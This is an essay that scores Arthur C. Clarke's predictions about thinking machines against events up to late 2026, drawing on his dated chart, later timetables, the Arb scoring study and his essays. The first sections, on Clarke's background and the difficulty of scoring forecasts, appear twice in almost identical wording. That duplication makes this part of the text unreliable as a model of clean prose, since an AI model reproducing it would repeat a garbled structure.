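# Arthur C. Clarke's predictions of machine intelligence, scored against events

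## Clarke as a forecaster, and how his whole record has been scored

Arthur C. Clarke (1917–2008) was a British science writer and novelist who made forecasts about thinking machines, on and off, for about forty years. He came from Minehead in Somerset, worked on radar during the Second World War, studied at King's College London and moved to Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, in 1956. Most people know him for *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but engineers remember his article in the October 1945 issue of *Wireless World*, a British radio journal. In it he proposed relaying broadcasts worldwide from three satellites 22,000 miles above the Equator, where a satellite orbits once every twenty-four hours and so stays over the same spot. According to the Clarke Foundation's *Arthur C Clarke*, he wrote more than seventy books.

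Clarke's forecasts of machine intelligence appear in several kinds of text. *Profiles of the Future*, a book of essays, was published in 1962 and revised in 1973, 1982 and 1999. Its chapter "The Obsolescence of Man", which dates from 1961, contains his main argument that machines will overtake people, and the book also includes a dated chart of future inventions. He returned to the subject in a 1964 BBC broadcast, in the short story "Dial F for Frankenstein" from about the same time, and in *2001* (1968), which features the computer HAL 9000. *July 20, 2019*, a book about daily life on that date, was published under Clarke's name in 1986. Around the turn of the century he published a year-by-year timetable, and the extract in Flashbak's *Arthur C. Clarke Predicts The World In 2100* dates human-level artificial intelligence to 2020.

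### What scoring requires

To mark a forecast right or wrong, a reader needs an event, a date and a stated test of whether the event happened. Forecasts about space travel can easily provide all three. In his first novel, written in 1947, Clarke dated the first impact of a rocket on the Moon to 1959, crewed satellites to 1970 and the Moon landing to 1978. He recalls these dates in the introduction to the 1999 edition of *Profiles*, which Arsov (2025) reproduces at length in *Quotes*. Nobody disputes what counts as hitting the Moon, so anyone can score these forecasts. Clarke got the first exactly right and put the other two nine years too late.

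Those are dated forecasts. An undated forecast names an event but no year, so a reader can judge only its content and the reasoning behind it.

Predictions of machine intelligence are much harder to score, even when they include a date. "Artificial intelligence" is a field of research, so it has no single date of arrival. "Human-level AI" usually means a machine that matches people across the full range of mental work, but the term leaves open which humans, which tasks, and whether one machine has to do them all. People also disagree about where to set the threshold.

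In the 1999 text, Clarke notes that computers had already translated languages, composed music and played good chess, all of which almost everyone would once have called impossible. Shortly afterwards, he describes most computers of the day as very fast morons that do only what their programmers tell them. Someone who had chosen chess as the test in 1962 would have had to declare the forecast fulfilled in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Clarke called that match a turning point but plainly did not think human-level AI had arrived.

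Other forecasters have done no better. Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* collected 95 predictions of when AI would come and found that the experts contradicted one another. Some of that is probably real disagreement about dates, and some may come from people predicting different events.

### "With what, not with when"

Clarke wrote in that introduction that it made no difference to his inquiry whether a thing took ten years or ten thousand: "My only concern is with what, not with when." He was surveying the limits of the possible, and he pushed each technology to its extreme as if the others did not exist. He warned that the chapters would therefore contradict each other, since perfect communication would leave people little reason to travel. Discover quotes a broader version of the same defence: "I've never predicted the future, or hardly ever. I extrapolate."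 Michael Crichton, later a novelist, made a similar allowance in *The Shape of the Future*, his 1963 review of the book for The Harvard Crimson, where he wrote that Clarke "is not always serious about his predictions".

For the essays, I think most readers would accept this defence.

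## Clarke as a forecaster, and how his whole record has been scored

Arthur C. Clarke (1917–2008) was a British science writer and novelist who made forecasts about thinking machines, on and off, for about forty years. He came from Minehead in Somerset, worked on radar during the Second World War, studied at King's College London and moved to Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, in 1956. Engineers remember him for an article in the October 1945 issue of *Wireless World*, a British radio journal, that proposed using three satellites 22,000 miles above the Equator to relay broadcasts around the globe. A satellite at that height orbits once every twenty-four hours, so it stays over the same spot. Most other people know him for *2001: A Space Odyssey*. According to the Clarke Foundation's *Arthur C Clarke*, he wrote more than seventy books.

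Clarke's forecasts of machine intelligence appear in both his fiction and his nonfiction. *Profiles of the Future*, a book of essays, came out in 1962, with revised editions in 1973, 1982 and 1999. It includes a chart of future inventions with dates, and the chapter "The Obsolescence of Man", from 1961, which contains his main argument that machines will overtake people. He returned to the subject in a 1964 BBC broadcast, in the short story "Dial F for Frankenstein" from about the same time, and in *2001* (1968) with its computer HAL 9000. *July 20, 2019*, a book about daily life on that date, came out in 1986 with Clarke's name on the cover. Around the turn of the century he published a year-by-year timetable, and the extract in Flashbak's *Arthur C. Clarke Predicts The World In 2100* gives 2020 as the year artificial intelligence reaches human level.

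### What scoring requires

To mark a forecast right or wrong, a reader needs an event, a date and a resolution criterion, which is a stated test of whether the event happened. Forecasts about space travel can easily supply all three. In the introduction to *Profiles* (1999 edition, reproduced at length in Arsov's *Quotes*, 2025), Clarke looks back at his first novel, written in 1947, which dated the first impact of a rocket on the Moon to 1959, crewed satellites to 1970 and the Moon landing to 1978. It is clear what counts as hitting the Moon, so anyone can mark these forecasts. He got the first exactly right and put the other two nine years too late.

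Those are dated forecasts. An undated forecast names an event but no year, so a reader can judge only its content and the reasoning behind it.

Predictions of machine intelligence are much harder to score, even when they include a date. "Artificial intelligence" is the name of a research field, so it has no arrival date. "Human-level" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or whether one machine has to do all of them. People usually use "human-level AI" to mean a machine that matches humans across the full range of mental work, but they set different thresholds for it.

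In the 1999 text, Clarke notes that computers had already translated languages, composed music and played good chess, which almost everyone would once have called impossible. Shortly afterwards he describes most computers of the day as very fast morons that do only what their programmers tell them. Someone who had chosen chess as the test in 1962 would have had to declare the forecast fulfilled in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Clarke mentions that match as a turning point, but he plainly did not think machines had caught up with people.

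Other forecasters have done no better. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala drew on a database of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that the experts contradicted one another. Some of the contradiction is probably real disagreement about dates, and some may come from people predicting different events.

### "With what, not with when"

Clarke wrote in that introduction that it made no difference to his inquiry whether a thing took ten years or ten thousand: "My only concern is with what, not with when." He was surveying the limits of the possible, and he described each possibility as if the others did not exist. He warned that the chapters would therefore contradict each other, since perfect communication would leave people little reason to travel. Discover quotes a broader defence: "I've never predicted the future, or hardly ever. I extrapolate."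 Michael Crichton, later a novelist, made a similar allowance in *The Shape of the Future*, his 1963 review of the book for The Harvard Crimson, where he warned that Clarke "is not always serious about his predictions".

The defence mostly works for the essays. "The Obsolescence of Man" gives no year for its claim that "the machine is going to take over", so nobody can call the claim late. Its content can still be judged, and it even has a loose outer limit, because just before the disclaimer Clarke says he cannot imagine any achievable technical feat taking more than a hundred years.

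The defence fails for the "Chart of the Future", which the contents list at Worlds Without End includes alongside the essays. The chart is a set of dated forecasts, whatever the introduction says. Clarke also scored his own dates when it suited him. A page or so before disowning any interest in "when", he claims 1959 as "a direct hit" and treats the two late dates as proof of his "innate conservatism". Since he took credit for the hit, it is fair to score his other dates too.

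### The Arb Research study

Only one systematic attempt has been made to score Clarke's whole record. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had been arguing that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. A common reply was that people who predict the distant future have a poor record. In 2022 he asked the research firm Arb to test that claim on people whom nobody had selected for being right. Karnofsky writes in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he half-remembered that science fiction had a "Big Three", searched for the phrase, and took the names that came up: Isaac Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

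Arb's Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin gathered 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction. They found predictions by pattern-matching and by eye, then worked with contractors to score them. They marked each prediction right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". They also labeled its closeness to technology, which separated claims about what machines could do from claims about their economic or cultural effects, and graded its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Most predictions had no date, so Arb generally gave them the average horizon of the same author's dated ones. The work took about eight weeks, and Arb offered readers five dollars for every cell it changed because of their complaints.

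Karnofsky's table gives these results for Clarke's forecasts that looked at least thirty years ahead. The hit rate is the number of correct forecasts divided by the total of correct and incorrect ones. The last column gives the rate if every ambiguous forecast is counted as a miss.

| Clarke's forecasts | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Hit rate | With ambiguous as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
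| All | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Technology only | 85 | 82 | 29 | 51% | 43% |
| Difficult (grade 4 or 5) | 14 | 10 | 4 | 58% | 50% |
| Difficult, technology, definite date | 6 | 5 | 2 | 55% | 46% |

Asimov scored 44% on the same overall measure and Heinlein 32%. By Arb's count, Clarke made 0.8 impressive predictions for each embarrassing one (roughly, an easy forecast that went wrong). Arb's own summary puts Clarke's hit rate at 48%. Karnofsky left out the few forecasts with a horizon under thirty years, and Arb kept correcting its spreadsheet after publication, so either could explain the one-point difference between their figures.

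Leech (2022) concluded in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky called their record "fine", but concedes that no benchmark exists for a good score, since getting half right could be impressive or no better than coin-flipping, depending on how hard the predictions were. He wavers on Clarke. At one point he finds Clarke's correct predictions less impressive than Asimov's, because many of them amount to saying that progress won't be too exciting, but later he calls them "pretty nonobvious". His examples support both views. In 1964 Clarke foresaw people reaching friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were, and doing business from Bali as easily as from London, perhaps within fifty years. In 1949 he expected robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983.

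### Luu's objections, and Clarke's file

Dan Luu, a software engineer, thinks the scoring was far too kind. Luu had graded a different set of futurists and found accuracy rates of 10% or less for those whose predictions were precise enough to count. In an appendix on Karnofsky and Arb, he objects that Karnofsky leaves near misses out of the total instead of counting them as wrong. He would throw out claims that something "may well" happen, because no outcome could refute them, and would mark wrong quite a few predictions that Arb marked right. He also points to Arb's admission that the predictions are mostly vague, and argues that the percentages are therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of precise forecasts, such as modern ones about AI.

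Accepting the near-miss complaint would lower Clarke's score by at most seven points across all his forecasts, and by at most nine in any row of the table. The complaint about vagueness is more serious. Arb's spreadsheet of Clarke's predictions counts a passage from *Profiles* saying that "we may one day have machines" that build solid objects from the atoms upwards as a correct forecast of 3D printing. Luu's rule would exclude it. But Arb's scoring can also be harsh. Clarke declined to give dates in the book, and he gave none for his prediction that surgeons would certainly be able to operate a world away from their patients one day. Arb assigned it the year 1997 and marked it wrong, with the note "Rare and dodgy".

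The difficulty grades also look unreliable. Clarke did better on the difficult predictions than on the rest, the reverse of what one would expect. Part of the reason may be how Arb graded the failures. The spreadsheet gives "antideath hormone therapy" starting in 2002 the lowest difficulty grade, meant for common knowledge in 1986, and gives flying cars a 2, the grade for expert consensus. If wild forecasts that failed are graded as easy, the difficult group has fewer misses and a higher hit rate. That group also has only 24 resolved items, so changing one verdict moves its hit rate by about four percentage points.

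Luu grants that, even after stricter marking, Clarke, Asimov and Heinlein still score well above the futurists he reviewed. Leech and Yagudin are among the people he thanks for comments. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a forum reply, mainly says that its writer would judge track records quite differently, and much of the disagreement is about standards. It is somewhat unfair to fault futurists for their certainty and then discard the sentences in which they hedged. But Luu seems right that a "may" with no probability attached can't be scored.

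In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer later tested whether a language model could do the scoring. He used OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 on a single newspaper article by Asimov, and nothing by Clarke. In the run he reports, the models found 10 of Arb's 14 predictions and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb; his summary puts agreement at over 60%. This supports Arb's scores less than it appears to, because the models' scores were generally harsher at first and Spicer adjusted the prompt several times to bring them closer to Arb's.

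### How much of the score concerns machines that think

Very little of Clarke's scored record appears to concern machine intelligence. Karnofsky complains that many of Clarke's predictions go deep into the details of rocketry. Of the first 41 rows in Arb's spreadsheet, three carry the theme label "AI". This sample probably overstates the share, because 36 of the 41 rows come from *July 20, 2019* rather than the space books. Another seven rows, under other labels, concern robots or computers taking on human jobs. Arb marked six of those right, including robots that inspect nuclear plants and computers that give doctors a second opinion, and marked the one about robot companions wrong.

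It is also unclear how much of the 1986 book is Clarke's. Flying Cars and Food Pills, a site about old visions of the future, offers a "jaundiced guess" that the book came from *Omni* magazine and that Clarke was letting others "borrow the magic of his name". The content gives this some support, because it is hard to believe that Clarke wrote both one of the book's passages and his 1999 foreword to *Profiles*. The passage, written as if from the future, says that the years from 1973 to 1993 brought "no tangible progress in space exploration", and Arb marked it right. In the foreword, Clarke calls the last four decades of the century the greatest age of exploration in history, and ranks the robot probes sent to the planets with the Moon landings.

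All three rows labelled "AI" come from this book. One is a remark that, with the military now paying for robots, "we should start worrying about a higher level of values". Arb marked it correct, although the grader called it "almost too vague to mean anything". Another is a forecast that computers would learn to program computers and that thousands of programmers would have to retrain. Arb marked it wrong for 2019, but that verdict predates language models that can write working software on any scale, and the forecast now looks more early than mistaken. The third forecast was that in 2019 AI would "be flirting with the beginnings of human-level abilities". It has a date and an event of sorts but no resolution criterion, and the grader settled on "Not right but not totally wrong".

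## The dates Clarke put in print, from the 1962 chart to the 2001 timetable

Clarke's "Chart of the Future", at the end of *Profiles of the Future*, lists past inventions as well as future ones. The University of Liverpool has a copy from the first British edition, under the title *Time chart full* (Clarke, 1962). According to The Engineer's *We are on a road to somewhere*, Clarke predicted the dominant technology of each decade up to 2100 in transport, communication, materials and manufacturing, biology, chemistry and physics. Most entries are two or three words long, too short to include a test for whether the prediction came true.

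Six of the predictions concern machines that think or handle knowledge. Clarke expected translating machines around 1970, artificial intelligence in the 1990s, a global library in the 2000s, robots around 2020, machine intelligence greater than man's around 2080, and a "world brain" in 2100.

Those dates are approximate, because accounts of the chart disagree. On the forum Pilots of America, tinerj lists fifteen entries and dates artificial intelligence to 2000 and the global library to 2010. The Engineer dates artificial intelligence to the late 1990s and the library to 2005. The science writer Tim Radford dates the library to 2000, in a piece that reappears as SwayBlog's *Profiles of the Future by Arthur C Clarke review*. An entry printed halfway between the lines for 2000 and 2010 would produce these three library dates if one reader rounded down, one rounded up and one took the midpoint.

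Rounding in opposite directions is probably part of the answer, but it can't be all of it. Radford and tinerj agree on 1970 for translating machines, 1980 for landings on the planets and 1990 for fusion power, and rounding ought to have made them disagree about those too. Clarke may also have moved entries when he revised the book. On the bibliographic site Author Wars, *Chart of the Future* covers the 1962 original, and separate pages cover the *Second Edition* of 1973, the *Third Edition* of 1982 and the *Millennium Edition* of 1999. Radford probably worked from the *Millennium Edition*, since he regrets having thrown out his old copy when it appeared. It is therefore uncertain whether the library belongs at 2000 or 2010, but no verdict below depends on it.

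The Engineer dates Clarke's chart to 1958, but according to the Clarke Foundation, he began the essays behind the book that year. The scores below count from 1962, when the chart appeared in print.

A blurb for Clarke's *Profiles of the Future* advertised "The Most Probable World of Tomorrow" and said that by 2100 machines would be more intelligent than the most intelligent human beings. Clarke probably did not write it, since publishers write blurbs, and in the 1999 foreword that Arsov reproduces he says that "the probable" is not his subject.

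### Ultraintelligent machines by 2001

About eight years after the chart, Clarke gave a far earlier date. In an article on life in 2001 for a Caltech magazine, he named two developments that would make any discussion of the future meaningless, contact with intelligent extraterrestrials and the arrival of ultra-intelligent machines. He said the second "will probably happen by the year 2001". The mathematician I. J. Good had coined the term "ultraintelligent machine" for one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities.

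The article is undated, but its contents indicate that Clarke wrote it in 1970. He describes the communications satellite Early Bird, launched in April 1965, as five years old, and expects the first Intelsat 4, which was launched in January 1971, to go up "next year".

He hedged the forecast heavily. Just before giving the year, he says "nobody knows when" either development will come, which is hard to reconcile with "probably" by 2001. The rest of the article is also written as if the machines won't have arrived. Clarke imagines a home computer that minds the children, answers the phone and does the tax returns, with "little slave robots" doing odd jobs around the house. He then wonders why anyone would bother to build complex robots when a few decades of breeding could produce an improved chimpanzee for the housewife of 2001. A society with machines far cleverer than any human would have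 little need for the chimpanzee. He had warned that "all bets are off" once such machines exist, so he may have set them aside to have something to write about.

Still, this is a hedged forecast for a definite year, 2001. "Probably" means more likely than not, whereas "may" would set no minimum probability.

Another dated forecast in the article helps calibrate Clarke's timing. He thought that within ten years homes would have a console with a screen, camera, keyboard and microphone, through which anyone could exchange pictures and text with anyone else. He described the device well but put it roughly twenty years too early.

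### The timetable of 2001

Flashbak and Open Culture's *Arthur C. Clarke Predicts in 2001 What the World Will Look By* both trace Clarke's year-by-year timetable, which runs to 2100, to Reader's Digest in 2001. Clarke may have drafted it earlier, and possibly published it earlier, since its forecasts begin with 2001 itself. A second version dates from 30 November 2001, when he spoke from Sri Lanka by video and phone to about 500 students and teachers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who was on the panel, posted the list three days later in *Arthur C. Clarke Offers His Vision of the Future* (2001).

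In both versions, artificial intelligence reaches human level in 2020, leaving "two intelligent species" on Earth, and human work ends in 2040. Many other details changed. In the magazine version, an atomic bomb goes off by accident in a developing country's armoury in 2008, while the talk puts the explosion in 2009 and doesn't mention an accident. Hunter-gatherer societies return in 2040 in one list and 2061 in the other. The first people land on Mars in 2021 in both, but Clarke told only the Massachusetts audience that they would get "an unpleasant surprise". He kept both machine dates while changing other entries, which is some evidence that he believed in them.

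Retellings have moved the dates further. Open Culture condenses the list by decade, so human-level AI appears under "By 2030". Someone who had read only that summary would think the forecast still had several years left.

In a disclaimer introducing the magazine version, Clarke said he believed all the unscheduled events "could happen", hoped that several would not, and invited readers to check his accuracy on 31 December 2100. Under the rule Luu applies to "may well", that "could" would disqualify the whole list. But Clarke asked to be checked and gave a year for every event, so excusing him from scoring because of that word seems too lenient.

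In the magazine version, Clarke's 2040 date depends on a "Universal Replicator" that makes any object from raw materials, so that agriculture, industry and work disappear. He does not have intelligent machines taking people's jobs. The list puts control of matter at the atomic level in 2015, as a by-product of household generators that tap "space energy". Its first energy forecast is a commercial device running on low-temperature nuclear reactions in 2002, an idea close to cold fusion, which Clarke was still defending in the 1999 edition of *Profiles*. Kurzweil thought at the time that the near-term energy dates were at least a decade premature, and none of those devices has arrived.

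If AI did end paid work by 2040, Clarke would be right about the year but wrong about the cause. He also contradicted himself about the replicator. The 1999 *Profiles* still said that such a machine, if anyone could build it at all, "lies far in the future, at the end of many social revolutions". In 1970 he had expected what he called "full unemployment" for a different reason. Society, he wrote, would soon have no function for people with only clerical or executive skills, just as it had none for manual labourers. That argument fits present worries about AI much better, but he gave no year for it.

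The 1986 book *July 20, 2019* appeared between these lists. Clarke wrote only its introduction and epilogue, so its forecasts about robots and AI cannot simply be attributed to him, and the table below leaves them out.

### The dates against events

Clarke's entries are short, so each needs two readings. The strict reading is based on his prose where he described the thing in more detail. Under the generous reading, anything that fits the wording of the entry counts.

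The difference is large for robots. In the 1970 article Clarke counts washing machines as simple-minded robots, and by that definition the entry for 2020 had come true before he wrote it. His household system of a central computer and small working machines is a much better test. By late 2026 software can do most of the computer's share, but the working machines are still being tested. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) reports that in a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That success rate is too low for a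 household servant, but Clarke's date doesn't look foolish.

Machines are much further along in purely mental work. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, appeared in November 2026. The hypothesis concerns prime numbers, and mathematicians had failed to settle it since 1859. That same month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, which had been an open problem for decades. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes the three researchers' statement that AI "entirely generated" the main ideas.

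Results like these don't establish human-level AI, which has to cover the full range of mental work. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, still treats even a modest version as a forecast. He calls it "minimal AGI", roughly an artificial agent that can do the kinds of mental task people typically can, and provisionally gives it a 65% chance of arriving before 2028 (Digg, November 2026, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*).

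In the table, "too early" means Clarke's date came before the event, and "too late" means it came after. The last four rows are for comparison and have nothing to do with AI.

| Forecast | Made | Date given | What had happened by December 2026 | Strict verdict | Generous verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating machines | 1962 | About 1970 | The US Air Force adopted the Systran program for Russian texts in 1970; fluent general translation came in the 2010s | Too early by over 40 years | Right |
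| Artificial intelligence | 1962 | 1990s | Chess computers beat the world champion in 1997; models that work across most subjects came in the 2020s | Too early by over 20 years | Right |
| Global library | 1962 | 2000–2010 | The web and search engines were in wide use by 2005; many books are still not freely available online | Partly right | Right |
| Robots | 1962 | About 2020 | Factory robots worked from 1961; general-purpose humanoids were on trial in 2026 | Too early by at least 6 years | Right |
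| Machine intelligence exceeds man's | 1962 | About 2080 | AI leads people in some fields, not in all | Open | Open, probably too late |
| World brain | 1962 | 2100 | The internet exists; Clarke's entry has no definition | Cannot be scored | Already true |
| Home communications console | 1970 | By 1980 | Home internet use spread in the late 1990s | Too early by about 20 years | Too early |
| Ultraintelligent machines | 1970 | Probably by 2001 | None existed in 2001 | Wrong | Wrong |
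| AI reaches human level | By 2001 | 2020 | Not in 2020; Legg's estimate still looks ahead in 2026 | Wrong | Near miss |
| Human work phased out | By 2001 | 2040 | People still work | Open | Open |
| Personal radio | 1962 | 1990 or a little before | Handheld mobile phones went on sale in 1983; handheld satellite phones in 1998 | Too early by about 10 years | Right |
| Planetary landings | 1962 | 1980 | Probes landed on Venus in 1970 and Mars in 1971; no people have | Wrong | Right |
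| Fusion power | 1962 | 1990 | No fusion power station existed in 1990 or for decades after | Wrong | Wrong |
| First people on Mars | By 2001 | 2021 | Nobody has landed | Wrong | Wrong |

Several of these verdicts need defending. The Engineer counts "artificial intelligence" as one of Clarke's "spot-on" predictions, but the name of a research field is nearly useless as a forecast. The strict verdict is based on what Clarke thought was still missing when the date arrived. He called most computers of the day morons, and in a postscript to the 1999 *Profiles* he admitted that a machine like HAL had proved far harder than enthusiasts imagined, though even 1992 had once seemed a reasonable date for one. This comes close to conceding that the 1990s entry had failed.

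Clarke judged his predictions about communications more leniently. The 1962 chapter describes a personal transceiver that can reach anyone on Earth, even in mid-ocean or crossing the Sahara, and also tells its owner where they are. In 1999 Clarke wrote that virtually everything in that chapter had happened "far sooner than I imagined". Ordinary mobile phones did arrive on time, but a handset that worked in mid-ocean reached the market only in 1998, some years after the date on his chart.

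Critics can also judge Clarke too harshly. Radford marks the chart's translation machines as simply wrong, and he takes the planetary landings to mean people walking on Mars and Venus by 1980. That reading is plausible given Clarke's devotion to crewed spaceflight, but tinerj gives the entry only as "planetary landings", and robot probes had made several by then. Radford also called the global library no more than "a tentative start". Clarke had promised in the chapter that readers could get copies of any document they might want, "from Magna Carta to the current Earth-Moon passenger schedules", and Magna Carta, at least, is easy to find.

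Clarke's forecast of a world brain is too vague to be proved wrong. Both it and the global library remind tinerj of the Internet. If they are the same thing, Clarke dated one invention twice, about a century apart. More likely he meant something that thinks as well as stores information, but the two-word phrase is too short to be sure.

Clarke's machine forecasts did not do obviously worse than the comparison forecasts in the table. Fusion, the Mars landing and the ultraintelligent machines of 2001 all failed under any reading, because the predicted events were clear enough to judge. Most of the successes count only if the forecasts are read leniently, which is a reason for caution about Clarke's overall hit rate of nearly one in two.

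### Parity and superiority

Clarke's main dates for thinking machines, in order of publication, are 2080, 2001 and 2020. The first two are for superiority, when machines surpass people, and are almost eighty years apart. The 2020 date is for parity, when machines draw level with people, so it is not a direct revision of the 2001 date.

The record is shorter if we compare only Clarke's predictions of when machines would surpass human intelligence. Between 1962 and 1970 he brought that date forward by 79 years, from 2080 to 2001. In 1964 he told BBC viewers that computers would stop being morons in "another generation". If the 1973 revision of the chart kept the 2080 entry, he then had both dates in print at once. The 2001 timetable has two intelligent species on the planet from 2020 and runs for another eighty years, but it has no entry for one overtaking the other.

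The parity date still limits how early superiority can come, since a machine that surpasses people at every kind of mental work must at least match them at every kind. Clarke's 2020 date for parity therefore put superiority in this full sense at 2020 or later, at least 19 years after the date he had thought probable in 1970. The timetable doesn't rule out 2021 or a return to 2080.

Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, which would make progress after that point very fast. If machines that merely match people can do the same, they might surpass us within a few years. Clarke's chart left some eighty or ninety years between "artificial intelligence" and machines that exceed us, which makes sense only if he expected progress between the two to be slow or used "artificial intelligence" to mean something well short of matching people.

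The abilities of real machines have also turned out to be uneven. In late 2026 AI can help prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, but the best language model fails 39 of 100 attempts to control a simulated body. Someone who took "exceeds" to mean "exceeds at mathematics" could judge the 2080 forecast fulfilled before the 2020 one.

Clarke's errors also differ greatly between the two events. If AI reaches parity with people in 2027 and surpasses them at everything in 2030, his 2020 would be seven years too early and his 2001 would be 29 years too early. The chart's 2080, which must have looked like the wild guess in 1962, would be 50 years too late.

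## What Clarke argued in essays and on the BBC in 1964

Clarke's chart and timetables give dates without reasons. He gives his reasons in "The Obsolescence of Man", a chapter of *Profiles of the Future* that first appeared in Playboy in July 1961. Arsov notes some of the differences between the 1962 and 1999 versions, but not all. For example, he does not flag the sentence about Deep Blue, which must be a later addition because the match took place in 1997. Where he notes no change, the wording could come from either edition.

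### The argument of "The Obsolescence of Man"

Clarke's argument starts with ape-like creatures that picked up sticks and stones about a million years ago. Using tools favoured an upright stance, nimble hands and smaller teeth, so, as he puts it, "tools invented man". The ape-men who first used them died out. He thinks the cycle is starting again, but this time the tool itself will be the successor.

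The parallel is weak because flint tools affected which apes survived but never turned into anything themselves. The story shows that a species' inventions can lead to its replacement, but Clarke still needs a separate argument that machines can think.

He finds it in the brain, which he treats as a physical device with about ten billion switches, the neurons, wired together. In *The Mind of the Machine*, a 1968 essay for the same magazine, Playboy, he gave a stronger version of the argument that doesn't depend on the brain being a machine. Even if the brain differs in some basic way from every non-living device, he wrote, a machine might still do the brain's work, just as aeroplanes fly better than birds although they are made of very different materials.

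Clarke also argues that a computer as powerful as a brain need be no bigger than a matchbox. In the 1950s engineers could pack a hundred thousand components into a cubic foot, and by the 1970s, according to the later text, a hundred million or more. The brain was still about a thousand times denser, but electronic parts were already a million times faster than neurons, so one part could do the jobs of many neurons in turn. On those figures, ten thousand components could do all the switching in a brain, although something would still have to store the state of the ten billion neurons between turns. Clarke also cites the mathematician John von Neumann's calculation that electronic cells could be ten billion times more efficient than living ones.

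A neurophysiologist said in the 1950s that an electronic brain would be as big as the Empire State Building and need Niagara Falls to cool it. In the 1962 edition, Clarke replied that engineers of the time could fit it on a single floor of the building, and he gave a matchbox as the theoretical limit. In 1999 he revised his estimate of what engineers could manage to the size of a human skull, and then, in a bracketed "Stop Press", to that of a matchbox.

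To answer people who said that no machine could be more intelligent than its makers, Clarke quoted Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". After ten to twenty hours of practice, draughts programs that adjusted their play by reviewing past games could beat the people who had programmed them. Wiener added that a machine may work so fast that people understand what it is doing only when it is too late to intervene.

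Clarke agreed about the speed, but he also saw "every reason to suppose" that machines would become far cleverer than the people who built them. Wiener was more careful, expecting that for a long time the brain would still be better at some level, though that level might keep moving upwards.

One of Clarke's supporting claims has so far proved wrong. He called the challenge of space the greatest single stimulus to machine intelligence, because machines can withstand extreme heat and cold and journeys that last centuries. Companies developed the language models of the 2020s in data centres on Earth, training them largely on text written by people.

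### From hardware to intelligence

Nearly all of Clarke's argument is about hardware. If he is right, no law of physics prevents people from building a machine with as much processing power as a brain. But the machine would need the right program to do anything useful, and he gives no reason to expect that anyone will find it. He also says that nobody expects to understand the brain's full workings in the foreseeable future, so copying the brain, one obvious way to get such a program, looks hopeless.

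By 1999, Clarke had revised his text to say that a computer as complex as the brain could in theory fit into a matchbox, but in the same chapter he still called most computers morons.

When Clarke first made the argument, programming was slow, detailed work. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, Burck (1964) told Fortune readers that a computer needed instructions on how to do a thing as well as what to do, with every rule written out in minute detail. To get it to do anything original, a researcher first had to instruct it how to be original. If that had remained the only method, a faster computer would only have followed the same instructions sooner.

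The solution was to let machines learn, which Wiener's draughts programs already did to a small extent. They gave a numerical weight to each feature of a position, such as the value of the pieces, and changed the weights to match the games they had won. People still had to list the features. A modern neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, also learns from examples, but it forms useful features itself during training. Training a large one takes an enormous amount of computation, so cheap, fast hardware helped people find the software. Clarke was right that hardware mattered so much, but he didn't give this reason.

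### "The Knowledge Explosion"

Clarke made the same case on television on 21 September 1964, in "The Knowledge Explosion", an edition of the BBC science series *Horizon*. TView's *Horizon (1964)* lists two other speakers, the historian of science Derek Price and the novelist Nigel Balchin.

In *Quote Origin*, O'Toole (2026) carefully transcribes the passage about machines. Clarke says the most intelligent inhabitants of the future world "won't be men or monkeys" but machines, "the remote descendants of today's computers". He calls the electronic brains of 1964 "complete morons" but expects that to change in "another generation". He predicts that machines will begin to think and eventually "completely outthink their makers". He doesn't find this depressing. He suspects that organic evolution has about come to its end and that mechanical evolution is beginning, so he thinks people should "regard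 it as a privilege to be stepping stones to higher things".

TechRadar's *We should regard it as a privilege to be stepping stones* (2026) omits the "I think" with which Clarke introduced the stepping stones, so his opinion reads as an instruction. The article also says he touted artificial general intelligence, a term that does not appear in the passage. O'Toole notes that the magazine The Listener printed a slightly different version in October 1964.

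If a generation is twenty-five or thirty years, computers should have stopped being morons by the early 1990s. Clarke didn't think they had. In a later interview for PBS's *NOVA*, *Sir Arthur C. Clarke's Vision of the Computer-Dominated Future*, he still calls the most complex computers "high-speed morons", and he kept the phrase in the 1999 chapter. Programs that could hold a sensible conversation on almost any subject arrived in the 2020s, so his prediction was about thirty years too early. Clarke gave no date for his claim that machines will eventually outthink their makers. As of late 2026, they do so in parts of mathematics but not in every field.

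Clarke also said that mechanical evolution would be "thousands of times swifter" than biological evolution. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees six or seven million years ago, and electronic computers have existed for about eighty years, a ratio of around eighty thousand to one. The comparison is loose, because engineers choose what to change in a computer and natural selection involves no choice, but it suggests that Clarke's estimate was, if anything, cautious.

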